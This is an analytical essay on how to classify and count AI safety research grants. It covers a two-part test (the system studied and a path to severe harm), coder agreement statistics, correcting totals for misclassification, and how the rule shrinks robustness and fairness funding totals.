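The first three come from the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. The researchers on the autonomous vehicle project name collisions as the hazard, and a collision involving one or two vehicles rarely hurts more than 50 people. A software fault across a whole fleet could be much worse, and workshop participants also raised this difference in scale. A coder who took that possibility seriously might answer "cannot tell" on harm, but the award would still fail on its object.

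The opening of the second award, *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, closely follows NSF's call. The full abstract on CPS-VO, a website for researchers who work on computer-controlled machines, never identifies a particular system. The closest clue is the hope that others will build "future-safe autonomous systems with embodied intelligence" on the results. Most readers would guess, probably correctly, that the project is about robots, but a coder should record a guess as "cannot tell".

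The Harvard project has a qualifying object, but its harm path depends on how general the planned "checks and fail-safes" are, since a safeguard against every kind of misbehaviour would also cover the dangerous kinds. The Harvard talk at the workshop was called "The Impossibility of Strong Watermarking". Marking text as AI-generated is a useful goal but hard to connect to 50 deaths in one incident, so some or most of the project may not qualify.

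The award on trustworthy machine learning is worth $600,000 over five years and is the closest of the eight to research on bias in language models. Its title, *Efficient and Trustworthy Machine Learning via Post-Processing*, does not specify the system studied. The Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *CS professor Han Zhao wins two NSF awards* identifies the system as language models and lists group fairness among the project's subjects. The award fails the harm criterion under California's figures, but it is less clear whether it would fail under Nvidia's list of hazards, which includes discrimination at scale.

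People who work on interpretability may object most to the fifth result. NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a platform that lets US researchers look inside large language models. Researchers might use it to find a hidden and dangerous goal in a model or to make a model more capable. The answer is "no" instead of "cannot tell" because the plan is clear enough, and the uncertainty is about who will use the platform and how. This decision affects how $9 million is classified, almost as much as the entire first round of the safety program, so an analyst should mention it beside the total.

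NSF's abstract for the unlearning award lists private user data, copyrighted material and unsafe instructions as content that a language model might reproduce and that the researchers want to be able to remove. "Unsafe instructions" could mean a recipe for nerve gas or bad advice about wiring a plug. A method that reliably removed any chosen knowledge would count, but the phrase "targeted removal" in the abstract doesn't establish whether this method could do that.

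The reactor award is the only clear "yes", though few people would think of it first as frontier AI safety. NSF is paying for defences that would screen what goes into a language model and check its advice before a reactor operator sees it. Without them, a manipulated model could give bad advice that leads an operator to make a mistake and cause an accident. The planned work would interrupt this path by catching the bad advice. But operators can reject bad advice, reactors have other safety systems, and the researchers will test their methods with data from a research reactor, which is much smaller than a power station's. If the experts who approve the list of paths considered this one remote, the answer would change to "no".

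Two of the awards are about fairness, and neither meets the criteria. The award on the court tool fails on both the system studied and the kind of harm. The award on language models fails only on the second, so it could qualify under a different harm threshold.

### Partly relevant awards

Large awards often combine several lines of research. NSF award 2505865 has four, and only the last is about "improving the robustness and safety of generative models". Another is about adapting foundation models to new fields with as little extra data as possible.

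Suppose the award is worth $6.5 million. An analyst could count all of it, none of it, or a quarter of it ($1.625 million). If the count already included five awards of $600,000 each, the total would rise from $3 million to $9.5 million under the first rule, stay at $3 million under the second, and rise to about $4.6 million under the third.

When an award covers several lines of research, the best default is to credit each line with an equal share. Counting the whole award as safety research would let a few big research centres dominate the total, while counting none of it would leave out real safety research that shares a grant with other work. Equal shares are imprecise because NSF doesn't publish how a project divides its budget, and the lines may cost very different amounts. The errors should partly cancel out over many awards, and an analyst can publish the totals from the other two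 methods as upper and lower bounds.

The share of an award that counts should also depend on the evidence about harm. This award funds safety research on "distribution shift", meaning conditions that differ from those in training, which could cause a severe failure or a trivial one. If it remains unclear how the shift would cause harm, between zero and a quarter of the award's value counts.

Splitting an award makes sense only when the project has separate tasks. The unlearning researchers hope to remove three kinds of content with one general approach, so dividing their award by three would misrepresent the work. If the method can remove dangerous knowledge, the whole award should count.

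### What "cannot tell" does to a total

Suppose coders read 100 awards and answer "yes" for 12, "no" for 58 and "cannot tell" for 30. The share that qualifies could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the unclear awards qualifies, to 42%, if all of them do.

Dropping the unclear awards and dividing 12 by the remaining 70 gives 17%. This assumes that the unclear awards qualify as often as the clear ones. Awards whose abstracts leave the object unclear probably qualify less often, because a team that studies a chatbot will usually mention it. An unclear harm path is weaker evidence that an award doesn't qualify, because the researchers may have seen no need to explain that a jailbreak defence would also block weapons instructions.

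More reading can narrow the range quickly. If coders resolve 20 of the 30 unclear awards and find that 4 qualify and 16 don't, the share lies between 16% and 26%. This range reflects only missing information, so an analyst working from a random sample has to add sampling error at both ends.

The range for money can be wider than the range for awards. If 99 of the 100 awards are worth $600,000 each and one of the unclear ones is worth $9 million, the qualifying share of the money lies between about 11% and 49%. Coders with limited time should therefore start with the largest unclear awards.

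### Filling the gaps

#### The funding call

A call for proposals can show which kind of system an award studies if it is specific enough. NSF's call for the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program is too broad for that. It mentions health care, criminal justice and finance, as well as "foundational learning-based systems that may be subsequently applied in many downstream domains". That description fits language models and many other systems.

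CSET runs a small grant program with a much clearer call, on "AI assurance for general-purpose systems in open-ended domains". The call is for research on whether anyone is likely to develop ways to assure the safety of large deep learning systems, since methods designed for older automated systems don't seem to suit them. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds research on keeping advanced AI systems aligned with human intentions and under control, which also gives a coder a strong hint about the system studied.

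According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted*, DARPA considered existing methods for assuring learning-enabled systems inadequate for foundation models. DARPA's call therefore makes a similar distinction between learning-enabled systems and foundation models, while NSF's program with "learning-enabled" in its name also covers generative AI.

In 2026 NSF and DARPA announced AI Forge, a plan for university research on AI and national security. Government agencies and frontier AI companies agreed on 15 research challenges in interpretability, control and robustness to attack. These are familiar topic categories, but the organisers also want to give university teams "frontier-scale compute, models and expertise". A project that uses these resources will probably study a qualifying system. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to its request for information.

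AI Forge will also be awkward to count. The organisers plan to revisit the challenges every six months, so an analyst should save the list that applied when each project began. A nonprofit will run the forum that selects and funds the projects, which may never appear as separate records in NSF's database.

A call describes what the funder wanted, and grantees may do something else. CSET's program also paid the Python Software Foundation to improve how people report security problems in a public library of software. That project isn't a study of a general-purpose AI model. Coders should therefore use the call only when the abstract is unclear. They will need it less often when project titles are specific, as with "LLM-Derived Guardrail for Frontier Models", a project in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*.

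#### Papers and other results

NSF's public repository links papers to award numbers, and a paper usually identifies the systems its authors tested. Software and data can help too. Award 2450546 funds an open framework for evaluating the safety of language models, with a collection of attacks and defences and a public competition. Once the researchers release the attacks, a coder can see whether they are meant to elicit weapons instructions or offensive jokes.

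A paper on language models doesn't prove that a particular award paid for that work, because researchers often credit several grants in one paper. Older awards also have more papers than newer ones, so coders who use papers wherever they exist will resolve more of the older awards, changing some from "cannot tell" to "yes". The count of definite passes could then appear to fall in recent years only because there is less evidence for newer awards. Coders can avoid this by keeping the abstract-based code and the revised code in separate columns and measuring trends with the first.

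University news stories are quicker to read than award abstracts but less reliable. Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, expects a project on autonomous systems to affect transport, space exploration, health care and power infrastructure. A coder looking for a path to severe harm could infer one from each of these four areas, but none would be based on the planned work.

#### Asking the funder

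Funders often have the information missing from an abstract. NSF required every proposal to its safety program to include a section headed "Components" that described the parts of the system under study, and it returned proposals without this section unread. NSF therefore has a description of the system for every one of these projects, but the public can't see these descriptions.

An analyst can email the program officer or the lead researcher, and a two-line question about a single award may well get an answer. The analyst can also request a funded proposal under the Freedom of Information Act, although this takes time and the agency may black out parts of the proposal. Both methods suit a few large awards better than hundreds of small ones.

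### What a funder could add to its forms

A funder could remove most of the "cannot tell" answers about the object with a few questions:

- Will you study a general-purpose AI model, a narrower AI system, machine learning in general, or no AI system?
- Will you study the model itself or use it as a tool?
- Which models do you expect to use, if you know?
- If you study a simpler system to learn about a more advanced one, which task will test the connection?
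- Roughly what share of the budget will go to each of these?

The funder should ask these questions after it has decided to fund a project, so that applicants can't improve their chances by choosing the fashionable answer. Researchers could update their answers in their annual reports, and the funder could publish each version with its date. Analysts could then see when a project switched from image classifiers to language models.

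Harm is harder to ask about on a form, because researchers who have to name a catastrophe will usually think of one. It is better to ask which failure or misuse the planned work would make less likely. Researchers can answer that from their own expertise, and the analyst can decide whether the harm is severe enough to count.

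## Checking agreement and correcting the total for errors

Even coders who follow a clear procedure will make mistakes. Before publishing a total, an analyst can check how often two coders give the same answer about the same abstract (consistency) and how often the answer is right (accuracy). Two coders can agree and both be wrong, so a good consistency score isn't enough to correct a total.

### Testing whether two people apply the rule alike

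The consistency test needs two coders who work separately from the same written guide. The guide should contain the rule, the stand-in clause, the approved list of paths to severe harm, and worked examples of hard cases. Coders also need practice. In *AI versus human coding of NIH grant abstracts*, Alkhatib, Jiwa and colleagues (2026) gave their coders three training sessions and a set of practice cases, and required at least 90% agreement before anyone coded alone.

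Both coders then read a random sample of awards. If they discuss their disagreements and rewrite the guide, they need a fresh sample to test the new version, because they already know the answers for the first sample.

The analyst should score the two halves of the test separately. Suppose one coder rejects an award because it studies the wrong system, and the other accepts the system but sees no path to severe harm. Their final answers match, although they disagree about both halves.

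*Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models* (Perlis, 2025) shows how much agreement between a model and a human can vary by label. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 8,897 mental health grants by the areas of mental functioning they addressed and by whether they covered several diagnoses. For each label, Perlis scored 150 abstracts without seeing the model's answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, ranged from 0.83 for social processes to 0.64 for movement and sensation. It was 0.66 for covering several diagnoses.

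People can agree almost perfectly about a concrete subject. In *National Institutes of Health funding for venous thromboembolism research* (Coute, Toy and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers used a guide with ten reasons to include a grant and six to exclude one to decide which of 163 grants were about blood clots in veins. Their kappa was 0.95. When Coute and colleagues added GPT-4o mini as a third coder, agreement among the three fell to 0.71 on a version of kappa for more than two coders. "A plausible path to severe harm" is much less concrete than a blood clot, so an analyst of AI safety grants should probably expect a kappa below 0.95.

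### Why high agreement can go with a low kappa

Suppose two coders read 100 awards, and each decides that five pass the test:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: yes** | 2 | 3 |
| **First coder: no** | 3 | 92 |

They agree on 94 awards, which sounds excellent. But almost any two people who say "no" 95% of the time will agree on most awards, even if they choose their "yes" awards at random. The agreement expected by chance is

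pₑ = 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905.

Kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the coders closed:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37.

Here pₒ is the observed agreement. The low score is a useful warning, because the total depends on the eight awards that at least one coder accepted, and the coders agreed on only two of them.

Some statisticians think kappa understates agreement when one answer dominates, and prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 for these coders is about 0.93. I trust kappa more for a count of rare awards, but it is best to publish the four numbers in the table so that readers can calculate either measure.

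### A test on 69,290 papers

The closest published test of such a rule is Silva and Oduro's classification of conference papers. They had a DeepSeek model assign each paper, from its title and abstract, to safety, ethics, reliability, or general machine learning. Their guide settles many of the borderline cases that would trouble a grant coder:

| Kind of work | Class |
|---|---|
| Robustness of narrow vision models | Reliability |
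| Robustness of language models and AI agents | Safety |
| Interpretability that gives general insight into models, even toy ones | Safety |
| Explanations for the people a decision affects | Ethics |
| Training methods that preserve privacy | Ethics |
| Attacks that extract training data from language models | Safety |
| Social bias in language models | Ethics, unless the paper treats it mainly as a frontier safety problem |

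The interpretability rule works like a lenient stand-in clause because it admits toy models without requiring a link to a larger model. Neither this rule nor the robustness rule requires an assessment of how severe the harm would be, so the guide is closer to the first half of the two-part test than to the second.

In the first stage of sorting, the model kept uncertain cases, because the second stage could remove wrongly kept papers but could not recover lost ones. This left 8,374 papers, about 12% of the collection. In the second stage, a newer version of the model used a much longer guide to score whether safety or ethics was a side note in each paper, a goal equal to others, or the main goal. Dropping the papers where it was a side note left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Using the long guide only on papers that passed the first stage cut the cost by about 81%.

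Silva and Oduro then used Gemma 4, a model from another family, to repeat both stages on samples of several hundred papers. They weighted the results to represent the whole collection.

| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paper or drop it? | 98% | 0.89 |
| Which of the four classes? | 95% | 0.85 |
| Is the concern more than a side note? | 85% | 0.46 |

The last kappa is low partly because 77% of the papers in the second stage passed. The published figures imply that chance alone would produce about 72% agreement, and the models' agreement exceeded that by only 13 of a possible 28 points. AC1 for the same question is 0.79. Silva and Oduro call this their weakest label and warn that it makes the counts of safety and ethics papers less certain.

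#### What the human check covered

Two language models may make the same mistakes. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), which used three models to classify passages of privacy policies, warns against treating agreement between models as equivalent to agreement between people. Models follow a clear instruction consistently, whether or not an expert would reach the same answer.

For the conference papers, one of the two authors labelled every case in the samples where the models disagreed, a total of 131 labels on 124 papers. The author agreed with the original model in 96 cases (73%). The author agreed with it in 29 of 34 disputes about whether the concern was more than a side note, so its labels may be better than a kappa of 0.46 suggests. The author agreed with it in only 12 of 30 disputes about whether to keep a paper at all. In the other 18, it had kept papers that the author would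 have dropped, such as work on "bias" in the statistical sense. The first stage was designed to err toward keeping papers.

This check can't show how accurate the classification is. It covers only disagreements, so it would miss any paper that both models misclassified in the same way. Only one person did the check, so nobody knows whether a second person would have given the same labels. Silva and Oduro acknowledge both limits.

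### Which half is harder to code

The first half of the test, about the system studied, is probably easier to code than the half about harm. The conference papers give some support for this, because the models agreed much more on a paper's class than on how central its concern was. But the comparison is inexact, since class is only a stand-in for the system studied, and centrality for a path to severe harm.

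In August 2026 another team published a tracker of 55,794 papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences since 2019. They also used a language model to read titles and abstracts, and found 2,328 safety papers (4.2%). They considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, but decided against it because they found that language models judged it poorly and that human judgments were sometimes contradictory too. They give no figures, so this is their experience rather than a measurement, but the judgment they were trying to make is very similar to the one about harm.

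An older test supports the same conclusion. In 2021 Alex and colleagues asked crowd workers and GPT-3 to identify research on the safety of transformative AI. Both had the written instructions and 50 labelled examples. Their answers were scored by F1, averaged over the two labels. F1 accounts for both wrongly included and missed papers, and a perfect score is 1. Five crowd workers voting together scored 0.61, and GPT-3 scored 0.66. Always choosing the more common label would have scored 0.34. The crowd labelled only 100 papers, so the gap between the crowd and GPT-3 is weak evidence that GPT-3 did better.

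Those scores show that the task was hard for people without expertise, though they don't measure what current models can do. Crowd workers beat GPT-3 on 8 of the benchmark's 11 tasks, but not on this one. Part of the difficulty probably came from having to judge motive, which the instructions called "inherently subjective". A harm rule based on the planned work should therefore be easier to apply.

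Identifying the system a project studies isn't always easy either. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) used abstracts to separate papers that use AI as a research method from papers that only mention it. They warn that using AI and developing it can be hard to tell apart, because building an AI application is sometimes the research question. A grant coder faces a similar problem when deciding whether a project studies a language model or uses one as a tool.

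Some questions about harm can be answered fairly consistently. When Silva and Oduro's two models judged whether an abstract mentioned any harm to people or social groups, kappa was 0.70. That question is about what the text contains, while identifying a path to severe harm requires judging what might happen. Coders may therefore agree more often if the guide splits the harm half into smaller questions, such as which failure the planned work would prevent and whether that failure is on the approved list.

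No published study has tested the two halves separately on AI safety grants. Several recent tests of language models on grant abstracts concern medicine, and not all of them measure classification. Alkhatib and colleagues found that raters scored ChatGPT's descriptions of what was new in a grant at 4.47 out of 5 for relevance and completeness, compared with 3.24 for descriptions by trained people. The raters also tended to score longer descriptions higher. A good description would help a coder, but the coder could still put the project in the wrong category.

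### Correcting a total

Once an analyst knows how often coders are wrong, simple algebra corrects the total. It needs two error rates:

- sensitivity (s), the share of qualifying awards that the coders accept;
- specificity (c), the share of other awards that they correctly reject.

If the true share of qualifying awards is π, the coders accept sπ of all awards correctly. They also wrongly accept a fraction 1 − c of the rest. The observed share p is the sum of the two:

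p = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π).

Collecting the terms with π gives p = (1 − c) + π(s + c − 1), and solving for π gives

π = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) applies this formula to labels from language models and traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

Suppose coders catch 85% of the awards that qualify and correctly reject 97% of those that don't. If they report that 6% of awards qualify, the corrected share is

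π = (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.82 ≈ 3.7%.

In a set of 1,000 awards, about 37 qualify. The coders find 31 of them and miss 6, but they also accept 29 of the 963 awards that don't qualify. So nearly half of the 60 awards they accept don't qualify, even though each coder's error rates look acceptable.

Even careful coders can have a catch rate of about 85%, because an award has to pass both halves of the test. If coders recognise 95% of qualifying systems and 90% of qualifying harm paths, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will accept 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, of the awards that should pass.

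#### Why rare categories suffer most

False positives come from the awards that don't qualify. When qualifying awards are rare, there are a great many others to make mistakes about.

| True share | Observed share | Part of the observed total that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8% | 78% |
| 3.7% | 6.0% | 48% |
| 10% | 11.2% | 24% |
| 17% | 17% | 15% |
| 50% | 44% | 3% |

The table uses the same error rates throughout. When the true share is about 17%, the coders wrongly accept as many awards as they miss. They report too many awards when the share is lower and too few when it is higher.

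*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to find security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. The classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%, and it flagged 26.1% of the add-ons. Correcting for its errors raised that share only to 26.5%, because the false positives and false negatives almost cancelled out. With the same error rates, the correction would reduce an observed share of 6% to about 0.3%.

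Many published counts of grants are not corrected for errors. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used a language model to classify 58,746 grants and found that 15.9% involved AI in a substantial way, but it gave no error rate. If the error rate were the same as in the example above, the correction would only reduce 15.9% to 15.7%, but it would reduce the reported share of AI grants that concerned health disparities from 5.7% to 3.3%.

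Safety papers are also rare, with Silva and Oduro's 2,182 making up about 3% of their collection. If their procedure wrongly accepted just 1% of the non-safety papers, about 670 of the 2,182 would be mistakes. Their two-stage design probably keeps the error rate below 1%, but checking only the disagreements can't confirm that.

#### How uncertain the correction is

The corrected share depends heavily on specificity. If the observed share is 6% and sensitivity is 85%, the corrected share is 4.8% at a specificity of 98% but about 1.3% at 95%. With specificity fixed at 97%, raising sensitivity from 75% to 95% only lowers the corrected share from 4.2% to 3.3%.

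If the observed share is lower than the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which measured how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points, replaced such results with zero. Its classifier had error rates close to those in the example (87.1% sensitivity and 96.8% specificity). But the specificity was estimated from only 94 cases, 3 of which were misclassified, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%. The study accounted for this uncertainty by repeating the calculation 10,000 times with randomly varied error rates.

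A grant analyst would face the same difficulty. Suppose experts audit a random sample of 200 awards and find that 7 qualify. If the coders accepted 6 of those 7, their sensitivity could be anywhere from 49% to 97%. If they also wrongly accepted 6 of the other 193, their false-positive rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 6.6%. Even if the uncertainty in sensitivity is ignored, the corrected share could be anywhere from zero to 5.5%. Publishing "3.7%" without that range would be misleading.

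*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for documented pregnancies in police crash reports, describes an extreme case in which about one record in a thousand qualifies. At that rate, unless specificity is nearly perfect, false positives outnumber true cases and the corrected count is meaningless. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports that an earlier search had selected, 78% of which qualified.

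### Designing the audit

The same idea helps with grants. Few awards pass the test, so experts can reread all of those that do, and then a random sample of the rejected ones. In the example of 1,000 awards, the experts would reread the 60 accepted awards and confirm 31. If they also read 200 of the 940 rejected awards and found 1 that qualifies, the best estimate of the number missed would be 940 / 200, or about 5. The corrected total would then be 36 awards, with a plausible range of about 32 to 57.

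This takes 260 readings instead of 200, and it rules out a true share near zero. It also identifies which awards to remove, which improves the money total as well as the count. The random sample of rejected awards is essential because rereading only the accepted ones can lower the total but not raise it.

If a language model has coded thousands of awards, an analyst can also correct the total without estimating the two error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes one way to do this, PPI++. It starts with the share of awards that people find to qualify in a random audit, then adjusts it by the difference between the model's share for all awards and its share for the audited ones. Suppose people find that 4% of the audited awards qualify, while the model accepts 7% of those awards and 6% of all awards. The audit sample seems to contain slightly too many likely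 candidates, so a full adjustment lowers the estimate from 4% to 3%. In practice, the analyst chooses how much of the adjustment to apply so as to reduce random error.

All these methods treat the experts' answers as correct. That is usually reasonable for the object of study, since the experts can look up what the researchers built. But experts may disagree about the harm path, and no formula can correct for that. The analyst can show how the disagreement affects the total by calculating it once with each expert's answers.

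The formula accepts only "yes" and "no", so the analyst also has to decide how to count awards marked "cannot tell". The analyst can run the correction twice, counting these awards first as "no" and then as "yes", and measure the error rates separately for each version.

Error rates may also differ between large and small awards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem with online posts. If the most viewed posts are also the hardest to classify, error rates from an ordinary sample will give the wrong correction for the share of views. Similarly, a multimillion-dollar centre with several lines of research is harder to code than a small project with one, so error rates calculated per award may not properly correct a total in dollars. Experts should check all the largest awards, and the correction formula should be applied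 only to the rest.

Error rates can change from year to year. An abstract from 2018 might use the term "neural networks" where one from 2026 uses "large language models", which makes the system studied easier to identify in the later award. If coders miss more of the older awards, applying the same correction to every year will exaggerate growth. An audit for a trend should therefore sample awards from every period.

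### Comparing abstracts with papers

The experts in the audit read the same abstracts as the coders, so the audit can check whether the coders read them correctly but not whether the abstracts describe what the researchers went on to do. An analyst can test that by comparing a sample of abstract codes with the papers those awards produced.

*Strategic decoupling between grant and publication language in AI and cancer research* (2026) shows one way to match grants with papers. It paired 400 grant abstracts from the US and China with papers from the same grants, and used a language model to score the wording of both. When a grant had several papers, it used the most cited one. That works for comparing language, but a count of grants needs a random selection or all of the papers, because the most cited paper may come from a side project.

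A small version of this check might use 60 finished awards chosen at random. One coder would classify the abstracts, and another would classify the papers without seeing the first coder's answers. Suppose the first coder classifies 50 of the awards as studying narrow systems, but the papers show that 5 of those mainly studied language models. Then about a tenth of the awards counted as narrow are misclassified, and the analyst can report that error rate beside the total.

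Castro-Torres and colleagues ran a similar classification on several hundred thousand full articles and got results consistent with those from abstracts. The match for grants may also be good, but it is likely to be worse, because a grant abstract describes a plan, while those abstracts summarised finished work.

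## What the rule does to robustness and fairness totals

The best evidence on how much the two-part test would cut a robustness or fairness total comes from two teams that classified many of the same conference papers. One team sorted by topic, and the other also considered the system studied.

### The same papers under two rules

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. To find the two groups, they searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. The safety list includes "loss of control" and "power-seeking", but also "out-of-distribution", "interpretability" and plain "testing".

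Roytburg and Miller tested the lists of terms on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The lists caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but their false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. They therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the title and abstract of each of the 11,831 papers that matched a term and decide whether its main topic was AI safety, AI ethics or neither. The model kept 6,442 of them.

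The model's instructions described safety as making "advanced AI systems" robust, reliable and well behaved, and listed robustness and interpretability as parts of it. They didn't define "advanced" or tell the model to reject narrow systems, so in practice this is a topic rule. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with 109 and the other with 113. The two agreed with each other on 111, or 92.5%. Roytburg and Miller report that figure as Cohen's kappa, but it appears to be the simple percentage of agreement.

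Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of these papers in their own collection and compared the labels. Explainability is a separate category in the data, although Roytburg and Miller count it as safety.

| Label under the topic rule | Papers | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% | 9.6% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% | 18.3% |
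| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% | 81.1% |

Only about 514 of the 1,882 safety papers kept that label. The 31.0% that moved to reliability are the clearest effect of classifying papers by the system studied. In Silva and Oduro's guide, reliability includes the robustness of narrow vision models and work on measuring how uncertain a model's predictions are.

According to Silva and Oduro, the 32.1% of papers that moved to general machine learning use safety vocabulary in another sense. Their example is "conservative" reinforcement learning, in which a program is cautious about actions that its training data barely cover. A careful topic-based count would have excluded many of these papers too, so the object-based rule isn't responsible for the whole drop.

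The 9.6% that moved to ethics probably include training methods that preserve privacy and studies of social bias in language models, since the guide assigns both to ethics.

Explainability papers were spread more widely across the categories. Under the guide, papers that explain a narrow model's output after the fact count as reliability, and the rest count as either ethics or safety.

The narrower rule also moved about 98 ethics papers into safety, where they made up roughly one in seven of the matched papers. One likely reason is that Roytburg and Miller treat privacy as an ethics topic, while Silva and Oduro count attacks that extract training data from language models as safety.

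The size of the cut depends on where researchers publish. At FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, Silva and Oduro put 97% of the matched papers in either ethics or safety. At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, the share was only 37%. An agency that mainly funds technical machine learning should therefore expect its topic-based total to shrink more than that of an agency that funds research on AI and society.

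These rates come from the first stage of Silva and Oduro's sorting, which deliberately kept doubtful papers. The second stage confirmed only 69% of the safety papers. If it confirmed the matched papers at the same rate, about 19% of the original safety papers would remain instead of 27%.

### Applying the rates to NSF's shares

The table multiplies the Federation of American Scientists' estimates for NSF's computing directorate in fiscal years 2018 to 2022 by the rates for papers. The results illustrate the possible scale of the effect and are not estimates of what NSF spent.

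| Topic | Share of AI funds, by topic | Papers that count as safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6% | 27.3% | 1.6% |
| Interpretability | 2% | 19.2% | 0.4% |
| Fairness | 2% | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| Total | 10% | | 2.1% |

Out of every $100 million of AI funding, the three topics would go from $10 million to about $2.1 million.

The robustness result depends on the assumptions. The federation's analysts read each abstract, so they probably rejected most projects that only sounded like safety. Leaving out the papers that moved to general machine learning raises the share that stays from 27.3% to 40%, and the result from 1.6% to 2.4%. Using the stricter share of 19% instead lowers the result to 1.1%.

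Even 1.1% is probably too high for awards made between 2018 and 2022. The papers date from 2020 to 2025, and there was little safety research on language models in 2020. For that year, Silva and Oduro found 34 safety papers among 6,946, and more than half were about interpretability. Only about six dealt with attacks, defences, alignment training or evaluations. By 2025 there were roughly 770 papers on those four topics.

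Roytburg and Miller's safety category also differs from the federation's robustness category because it includes alignment, jailbreaks and loss of control, which more often concern language models. A larger share of it should therefore still count when work is classified by the system studied.

The rates also don't reflect the second condition of the two-part test, a path to severe harm, because Silva and Oduro didn't require it. Of their 2,182 confirmed safety papers, 28 (1.3%) were mainly about controlling untrusted AI, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Many of the others, such as those on general jailbreak defences, would still meet the harm condition. But most of the 0.4% for interpretability would be excluded if coders treated those awards like the National Deep Inference Fabric, which failed that condition.

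The 1.6% figure may be too low for current awards. Language models are now a common subject of robustness research, and awards such as NSF 2442716, on foundation models, fund work that a typical 2018 applicant would not have proposed. Roytburg and Miller's collection also lacks the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine-learning conference, so it underweights the most recent work.

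### Fairness depends on the harm threshold

The 0.1% result for fairness is the least informative of the three. Silva and Oduro's guide classifies most research on social bias in language models as ethics, so a fairness paper usually fails because of its topic, whatever system it studies. A project on bias in a language model passes the two-part test's condition about the system studied.

Silva and Oduro's 254 papers on race give a better idea of how many fairness projects would pass that condition. Only 1 of the 17 papers from 2020 (about 6%) studied a language model or another generative model, compared with 37 of the 69 from 2025 (54%).

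Silva and Oduro found the generative models by matching keywords and call their count approximate. Some of the models may be image generators that aren't general enough to qualify, and race is only one subject within fairness. Half of the collection's 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination are about who gets a loan, a job or some other benefit, and many tools for those decisions are narrow. The true share for all fairness research in 2025 could be well below 54%, but the direction is hard to doubt.

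Suppose an agency spends $2 million of every $100 million of AI funding on fairness, and the systems studied follow the pattern in the papers on race:

| | 2020 pattern | 2025 pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness funding, by topic | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Passes the condition about the system studied | $0.1 million | $1.1 million |
| Also passes on harm, with California's figures | About zero | About zero |
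| Also passes on harm, with Nvidia's list | Up to $0.1 million | Up to $1.1 million |

The harm threshold hardly matters with the 2020 pattern, because nearly all the money is already excluded based on the system studied. With the 2025 pattern, the threshold determines whether more than half of the money counts. The $1.1 million is an upper limit because Nvidia's list covers only frontier models.

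### Cancelled and reworded awards

US fairness funding also changed in 2025 for reasons unrelated to counting rules. In April, NSF (2025) announced that projects with an impact "limited to subgroups of people based on protected class" no longer fit its priorities. It cancelled awards on subjects including diversity, environmental justice and misinformation.

AI fairness research was vulnerable to this policy because much of it tests whether a model treats people differently by race or sex. One of the cancelled projects studied how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*. Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) reported that an early round of cancellations covered about 430 awards worth $328 million, including some for work on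 AI and deepfake detection.

NSF told applicants there was no list of words to avoid. But in court documents from July 2026, it said it had used a keyword list to choose which awards to cancel, without assessing each one individually, Higher Ed Dive reported. The list came from the 2024 report behind Senator Cruz's database and included "biases" and "equitable". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science*, most of the ordinary science projects in that database promised outreach to women or minorities in their abstracts.

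Nobody appears to have published how much AI fairness funding NSF cancelled. Most of the cancelled awards were probably not for computing research. NSF had cancelled more than 1,700 awards by late May 2025. AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reported that 800 came from the science education directorate and nearly 300 from the social science directorate, which leaves about 600 for all other fields.

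Searching for diversity terms wouldn't give the amount either. The Urban Institute, a think tank, found at least one such term in nearly 90% of the cancelled NSF grants, according to KAZU (2025), a California radio station. But about half of the grants NSF didn't cancel also contained one, according to Campus Reform's *NSF cancels $1.1B in grants, most tied to DEI programs*. An analyst has to code the fairness awards first, then look up each award number in a list of cancellations.

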